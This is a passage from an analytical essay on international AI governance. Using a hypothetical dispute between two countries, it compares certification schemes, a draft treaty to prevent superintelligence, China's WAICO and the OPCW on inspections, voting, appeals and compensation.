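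B's certificate would not stop A from withdrawing the model. Governments that rely on ICAO's standards still add their own, and Britain's decision on Sharm el Sheikh was about one airport. A could use the IAIO's network to contact B's regulator, which could order a fix for every country at once. If A ignored a quick and effective fix, a WTO panel would be less likely to accept that withdrawing the model was necessary.

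B might also refuse an audit. Arms control offers some evidence of what happens then. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but this was difficult to confirm without inspections.

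The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites, but it can only report what it finds. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members then have to agree on what to do. The IAIO plan avoids this step because members would already have written the trade bans into their laws. B would know the consequences before refusing. A refusal is also easier to detect than a breach. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty banning them. The treaty had no formal inspections, and the world learned of the program from defectors.

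B could challenge the resulting ban at the WTO. If B had never applied for certification, it would have difficulty arguing that the IAIO's auditors would have been biased. The WTO Appellate Body declined to speculate on whether Malaysia would have received an American certificate, because Malaysia never applied for one. B could still challenge the ban itself, and it would have a good case if A refused a model that had passed A's own tests. A couldn't blame the IAIO for a bad decision, because the ban would be A's law.

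### Objections to certifying countries

A country with a good regulator can still release a dangerous model. If the IAIO audited each country every three years and a developer released a model every four months, nine models would come out between audits. The auditors could reduce this problem by checking results, as FATF does. For example, they could rerun the regulator's tests on three of the nine models, chosen at random, using the interface that customers use and without seeing the weights. If the regulator had tested one model badly, the auditors would have a one-in-three chance of choosing it. This would give regulators a reason to be careful, but the certificate still wouldn't guarantee that a model was safe. An importing country would be wise to require the certificate for entry and keep testing models itself.

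The more serious objection is that a certifier cannot shut out the countries that matter most. Both ICAO and FATF began with American support. President Roosevelt invited governments to negotiate the aviation treaty in September 1944, and 52 of them took about a month to agree on it. FATF also formed quickly once France and the United States backed it. The US government now opposes even a UN panel of scientists with no power over anyone. If the excluded country were the United States, a trade ban would hurt IAIO members too, whether it came from certification or a treaty. Nor could members threaten to withhold chips from a country that has most of the world's AI computing power.

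*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, replies that a few major players could start with a partial agreement and let the trade incentives draw in others. The plan also tries to reassure powerful countries by letting them regulate their own developers and giving them more say on the board. These are good reasons for the United States or China to join a scheme they already favour, but they put little pressure on a country that opposes it. A group of medium-sized countries could probably make the plan work among themselves, but most frontier developers would be outside it.

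Standards can also fall behind the models. Suppose testing is required above a threshold of 100 units of training computation, and a developer finds a method that needs only a tenth as much. Its next model could match today's 100-unit models with only 10 units, so nobody would have to test it. The IAIO would need to lower the threshold to 10, but the developer and its government would want to keep the method secret from rivals.

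Trager and colleagues have a partial answer. Regulators can estimate how efficient training has become by comparing a model's computation with its scores on standard tests, without learning the training method. For more sensitive matters, they suggest that the IAIO could adopt a standard that a government recommends without explaining it. That would be quick but would work badly in a trade dispute, where a panel expects to see the reasoning behind a measure. A limit on break-ins would avoid much of this trouble.

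### What exists so far

Since 2025, certification of companies and their systems has progressed more than certification of countries. In most industries, private firms certify products and a national accreditation body checks the firms. Two networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), let countries recognise each other's accreditations, so exporters don't have to repeat the same tests. Faveri and colleagues want to extend both networks to AI. Certified companies would get into foreign markets more easily, and regulators with different laws could rely on the same accredited checks. Unlike the IAIO's country audits, these checks would examine particular systems. But companies usually pay their certifiers, which raises the same worries about neutrality as paid evaluators do.

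*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index published in November, scores countries on their capacity for this sort of cooperation. It checks whether a country has signed an agreement on AI with another regulator and whether its market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. It also credits countries whose accreditation bodies have joined an IAF or ILAC arrangement, even if they joined for unrelated work such as certifying toys or medical laboratories. The index relies on public searches, which turn up signed documents more easily than evidence that officials use them. FATF's effectiveness reviews also assess how well measures work in practice, and an AI certifier would need similar reviews.

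*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas and an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. IAIO auditors would have the same problem if B's government claimed that a model belonged to a defence programme. They could at least insist that B's ordinary rules apply as soon as anyone offers the model for sale.

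China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from a World Internet Conference programme, presents the organization as a Chinese contribution to global governance. The paper also calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards as soon as possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the IAIO plan, co-led the programme, and its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. If either China or the United States sponsored a certifier without the other, each would probably distrust the other's certificates, and countries that buy models from both would have to do their own testing.

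## A safety body that rules on disputes itself

Certification would leave A and B to settle the withdrawal case between themselves or at the WTO. A safety treaty could instead create a body that investigates the model, decides whether it is too dangerous and tells governments what to do. No such body exists for AI. Researchers have drafted proposals for several, and in July 2026 China and its partners founded an organisation that has a council but no power to judge models.

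### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan, a full treaty text with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at every mental task.

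The members, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could refuse. Governments would also restrict research that makes training cheaper and put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses.

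A common limit would remove B's main grievance in the withdrawal case. If one unit of training computation is 10^24 operations, the 120-unit model and A's 95-unit model would both be far over the limit, so nobody could legally train either once the treaty took effect. A would then gain nothing by preferring 100 units to 80. Countries would argue instead about whether someone had trained a model in secret, or whether a project deserved one of the exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

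Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No tribunal could test for that, so the article presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a weather model with twice the permitted computation would probably help its case little by showing that the model only forecasts weather.

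Article III would create a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. It would also create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which would appoint the technical body's director-general and could dismiss them. The Council's members would pay the budget, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council would act only by consensus. In an emergency, the director-general could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

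Under Article XI, any member can accuse another of breaking the treaty. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar request. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions.

The Council can also order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would stop someone from driving away with chips, but a developer could still send a model's weights out over a network.

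If the Council acted on the day the explanation fell due, inspectors could be on site about a week after the complaint. But the two articles set no deadline for the Council, and its decision is the step most likely to stall. Both members must agree to an inspection, and nothing in the draft stops an accused member from voting. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own data centres.

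When the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the country give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions."

Article XII allows these actions, which range from cyberattacks on a project to the seizure of chips and air strikes on a data centre. A member needs credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. It must try milder measures first unless there is an emergency, keep its action proportionate, and publish the conditions under which it will stop. It doesn't need the Council's permission, though the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

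Scher and colleagues set such short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. The procedure would work poorly against the United States and China, the two governments most able to carry out an attack, because neither would be likely to vote that its own strike had been unnecessary.

Leaving the treaty would be hard as well. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The Council's members can amend the treaty for everybody by agreement among themselves, while other countries can only submit suggestions. A small democracy could therefore be bound by rules it never accepted and be unable to leave with its AI industry intact. That is a serious defect by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which requires the continuing consent of democratic states.

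### Why a council and not a court

Scher and colleagues defend the council with two main arguments. No agreement can work without the United States and China, so decisions have to reflect their power, and a treaty is easier to adjust quickly when few governments must agree. They took much of the dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also gives disputes to an Executive Council.

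The argument from power is stronger. Even in a dispute over steel, the United States told the WTO that no panel may judge its security interests. It would hardly let judges rule on superintelligence, and China probably wouldn't either.

A court can meet the draft's deadlines, at least for a temporary order, but a powerful government can ignore the order. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day.

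Judges would also struggle to assess how close a project is to superintelligence, since the evidence would be technical and the experts divided. They could more easily decide whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, or whether the Council had excused one country for something it punished in another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two members in a dispute can agree to take it to the International Court of Justice, but the dispute article in the AI draft has no such option.

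The draft also makes inspections much easier to block than the convention does. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Under the AI draft, an inspection happens only if every Council member agrees to it. The convention's rule is better, though no government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, perhaps because each feared being inspected next.

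### Treaties that pause models or build them

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Training above a set amount of computation would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The 2025 draft instead forbids large training runs whatever they produce, so governments that doubt the danger would have less to lose by signing the conditional treaty.

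Such a body's weak point is the audit. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing AI models is immature, and they quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be harmless in practice. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon.

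The burden of proof then matters a great deal. Righetti assumes governments must show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have written several treaty proposals, would require developers to show that their models are safe.

In the withdrawal case, A could meet Righetti's standard, since the model broke into other people's systems. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, A wouldn't need that evidence, because the developer would have to show that its safeguards work. 200 clean test runs wouldn't be enough, because an unprotected model can produce them by luck.

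Proposals also differ on which models a treaty should cover. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds that vary ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 operations in a treaty by Miotti and Wasil to 10^25 in one from the campaign group PauseAI. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate the chips would reach the lowest threshold in about 18 hours, so an international body using that threshold would end up supervising university departments.

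Any computation threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. With yearly reviews, the computation needed to reach a given ability could fall to a third before the limit was adjusted. With reviews every two months, the limit would loosen by only about 20% in between. Governments rarely renegotiate that often, so a treaty that relies on thresholds needs officials who can change them.

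Several researchers would go further and have the international agency build the most powerful models itself. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 operations for a "Multinational AGI Consortium", and a proposal by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 for a joint safety laboratory. Such an agency would understand frontier models better than any other body that might hear a dispute. But it would have a clear double mandate, because if it told A and B that their developers' models were too dangerous to train, it would be protecting its own monopoly.

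### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the rest include Russia and Brazil. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

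Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, went through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, training people, and aligning national rules and technical standards, none of which involves ruling on whether a model is dangerous.

WAICO's council gives each country one vote. Anna Sytnik (2026), in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, writes that members are to settle disputes by consulting each other, with no compulsory arbitration, and that the agreement creates no permanent body of independent scientists. If A and B both joined, WAICO could host their talks but could not rule on their dispute.

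A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters on 9 November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Magliveras speculates about a more ambitious role, in which WAICO might adopt legally binding principles for AI without a new treaty, and the United Nations would then find them hard to leave out of its own discussions. The agreement doesn't commit anyone to this.

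The voting rules would make such principles fairly easy to adopt. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras puts it at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is more than 13.) With the 38 founding members China now counts, 26 would have to attend and 18 could decide, so fewer than half the members could adopt a rule.

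The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that if WAICO had just three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could carry a decision by voting for it while the other abstained.

China ratified first, and Russia's government accepted the agreement in November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). It is unclear whether a third country has followed. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

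No G7 or EU country has joined Waico. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join before the November summit of Pacific economies. The American government has instead drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, its own alliance on chip and AI supply chains. Sytnik describes Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, as the likely test case. If countries lose access to American technology by joining Waico, many will stay away whatever they think of its rules.

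WAICO's funding could also become a problem if the organisation ever judged disputes. Its council may accept money from governments, companies and individuals, provided the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. But Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of gifts. A developer could help fund the body writing the standard for its model.

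The table compares WAICO with the two treaty proposals and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Body | Who decides | Voting rule | Source of expertise | Power to sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Consensus | Technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, calls for sanctions or protective action | None in its dispute article |
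| Conditional treaty | Network of AI safety institutes | None in its summary | Audits overseen by the institutes | A pause in development | None in its summary |
| WAICO | Council, one vote per country | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | No permanent scientific body | None among its functions | Consultation only |
| OPCW | Council of 41 countries | Two-thirds of all council members | Its own inspectors and outside laboratories | Demands for correction; the full membership can suspend a country's rights | International Court of Justice, if both sides agree |

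### A vote on the withdrawal case

Suppose A and B belong to a safety treaty with a council of 15 countries. A finding needs ten votes, two-thirds of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Of the other 13 members, four depend on B's developer, three depend on A's developers, and six have no clear interest.

A asks the council to find that the 120-unit model is dangerous and to order its developer to restrict it everywhere until it is fixed. A, its three partners and the six uncommitted countries vote yes, giving exactly ten votes. B and its four partners vote no. If one uncommitted country had abstained, the finding would have failed. B's government therefore only has to persuade one of those six countries that abstaining would be wiser, and a tariff threat might be enough. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

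B then asks the council to make A test its 95-unit model. The motion passes with eleven votes, one more than it needs, from B, its partners and the six uncommitted countries. The council would have restricted a dangerous model and exposed a rigged threshold in the same week, which a WTO panel probably can't do. But this works only if the six uncommitted countries vote on the evidence both times.

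Barring A and B from voting would change little here. Nine of the remaining 13 countries would have to agree, and A's motion would get exactly nine votes. Losing one uncommitted country would still defeat it, because B's four partners could still vote. A better rule would also exclude countries that host the developer's data centres or earn a lot from its sales, though the council might then spend its first week arguing about which countries to exclude.

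A veto changes the result much more. If B is a great power with a veto, A's motion fails even with 14 votes in favour. If A also has a veto, B's motion fails too. The council then decides nothing, so A's withdrawal order stays in force under A's own law, B's model stays on sale everywhere else, and nobody tests the 95-unit model.

No country has a veto at the OPCW, so its council could rule against Syria, an ally of Russia, although it couldn't make Syria comply. In July 2020 the council voted to condemn Syria for using chemical weapons and gave it 90 days to declare the weapons it still had. The motion needed 28 of the 41 votes and got 29, with Russia, China and Iran against and nine countries abstaining. Syria ignored the deadline, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended its right to vote in the organisation.

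The United Nations Charter offers a compromise. When the Security Council deals with the peaceful settlement of a dispute, a member that is a party to it must abstain, even if it has a veto. Governments have rarely applied this rule. An AI treaty could make a similar rule harder to avoid by naming in advance the countries whose developers train frontier models and suspending each country's veto in disputes involving its developers. The United States and China would have to accept this before they knew whose model would be accused, and even then they might well refuse.

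### Speed, competence and a single mandate

Speed is the best argument for a body of this kind. The WTO dispute over genetically modified crops took 42 months, long enough for a developer to release ten new models. A council that can send inspectors within a week could examine a disputed model while people are still using it. Speed matters most for finding facts and issuing temporary orders, and less for deciding whether a country may permanently keep a model off its market.

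A permanent technical staff would also know more about AI than three trade lawyers advised by experts neither side objected to. The 2025 draft's technical body could test models trained under the treaty and would see the code and data for monitored training runs. But it would have to recruit from a small pool. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and most of them have worked for the developers. If the treaty succeeded, their expertise would also slowly go out of date, since nobody would be training frontier models.

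A single mandate is attractive because governments would no longer have to prove that a safety measure qualifies as an exception, as they do under much of trade law. It also biases the body towards caution, as it would a separate national safety agency.

Whether that bias is a fault depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an order to stop a model costs €1 billion. If the model could cause €2 billion of damage, the order is worth giving only when the chance of that damage exceeds 50%. If it could cause €100 trillion of damage, the order is worth giving when the chance exceeds 1 in 100,000. Scher and colleagues use roughly this reasoning to argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt.

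A weakness of the argument is that it depends on a probability as small as 1 in 100,000, which nobody can measure for a model that doesn't exist yet. A body that stopped projects on that basis could stop nearly anything. The rule would also be far too strict for break-ins, which do damage that people can count and mostly repair. A treaty body might reasonably use a severe rule for training runs that could lead to loss of human control and an ordinary balance of harms for a dispute like the one between A and B.

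### Capture, secrecy and error

In a council of two AI leaders, the governments themselves could capture the regulator, though the usual worry is that industry will. American and Chinese developers compete with each other, but neither country gains from letting a third catch up. Under the draft, the technical body can exempt a project from the training limits unless a Council member vetoes the exemption, so Washington could let a Chinese exemption pass in return for an American one. Other countries would see both exemptions approved and might never learn why.

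António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, argued nearly the opposite of Scher and colleagues at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after countries signed the WAICO agreement. AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", he said (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Guterres is right about legitimacy, but Scher and colleagues are right that decisions which ignore the two leading countries will have little effect. A council of 15 with no veto has more legitimacy but less power than a council of two.

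Secrecy makes capture and honest mistakes harder to detect. Much of the evidence about a hidden data centre would come from spies, satellites or intercepted messages, and governments don't like to reveal how they got it. Under the draft, the United States and China would receive all the technical body's information and also run their own investigations. An accused country might have to answer a charge without seeing the evidence.

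Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, documents appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency examined them and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The inspectors were able to find the error and free to announce it, but they could not stop a government that had already decided to invade. The draft's protective actions would allow the same sequence, with a data centre as the target and a review only afterwards.

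Such a body depends on the leading countries joining. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. If B stayed outside, a council could still advise its members to keep B's model off their markets, but it couldn't send inspectors to B's data centres or give the developer orders.

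### Whether commercial losses should count

B's developer would tell a safety council that a worldwide restriction costs it €4 billion. There is a good case for ignoring such losses completely. If they could raise the level of risk that the council accepts, the most widely used model would get the most lenient treatment, although it can also do the most damage. Developers would then have a reason to sell as widely as possible before anyone examined their safeguards.

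Losses should still count when the council chooses between remedies. If supervised access and a withdrawal would both keep break-ins within its limit, it should choose supervised access, which lets the developer keep some of its sales. If only a withdrawal would keep them within the limit, the council should order one, however large the losses. This is close to the WTO's necessity test, except that a body with its own technical staff could look for the cheaper remedy itself instead of waiting for B to suggest one.

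Some losses that look commercial are really harms to safety. If hospitals in A rely on the model to check prescriptions, switching it off overnight could hurt patients. The council should weigh that harm against the break-ins, because both fall on people it is supposed to protect. The developer's lost profit is a different kind of loss, one the developer can recover from.

Compensating a developer for lost profit would be better than weakening the order. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a foreign vessel on suspicion of piracy, but if the suspicion proves unfounded and the vessel did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. An AI council could likewise act quickly on incomplete evidence and pay the developer if the evidence turned out to be wrong. The money should come from the treaty's common budget, because if only the governments that voted for the order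 had to pay, uncommitted governments would have another reason to abstain.

### Who should hear an appeal

Under the draft, the Council can recommend a protective action and then reviews that action itself. An outside check would have to be quick and something that great powers might tolerate. The Security Council has already accepted one such check, after losing in another court.

In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of financing terrorism, and governments froze his money. He couldn't see the evidence or contest it. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that froze his assets because he had no chance to defend himself. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after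 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member sends the matter to the Security Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012.

An AI treaty could copy the voting rule, so that a reviewer's finding that an order was mistaken would stand unless every council member voted to overrule it. No country could then protect a bad order on its own. The Kadi case also suggests why a council might accept this. Governments would need their own laws to carry out its orders, and a developer could challenge those laws in national courts. Judges would be more likely to uphold them if the developer had already had a fair hearing.

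The International Court of Justice could hear appeals, but its judges lack technical training and it hears only disputes between states, so the developer would have to rely on B. A small standing panel seems better, perhaps with three judges and two engineers, none of them from A or B. It should check whether the evidence supports the finding, whether the accused could answer it, and whether the council treated similar models alike. It shouldn't reconsider how many break-ins are too many, because the members have already agreed on that limit.

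The order should stay in force during the appeal, since a dangerous model can cause harm before it is decided. That makes the deadline for a decision important. If the developer was selling €2 billion a year in A, a wrong order would cost it about €160 million in sales over a 30-day appeal. Over 42 months, the time the WTO took in its dispute over genetically modified crops, it would lose €7 billion.
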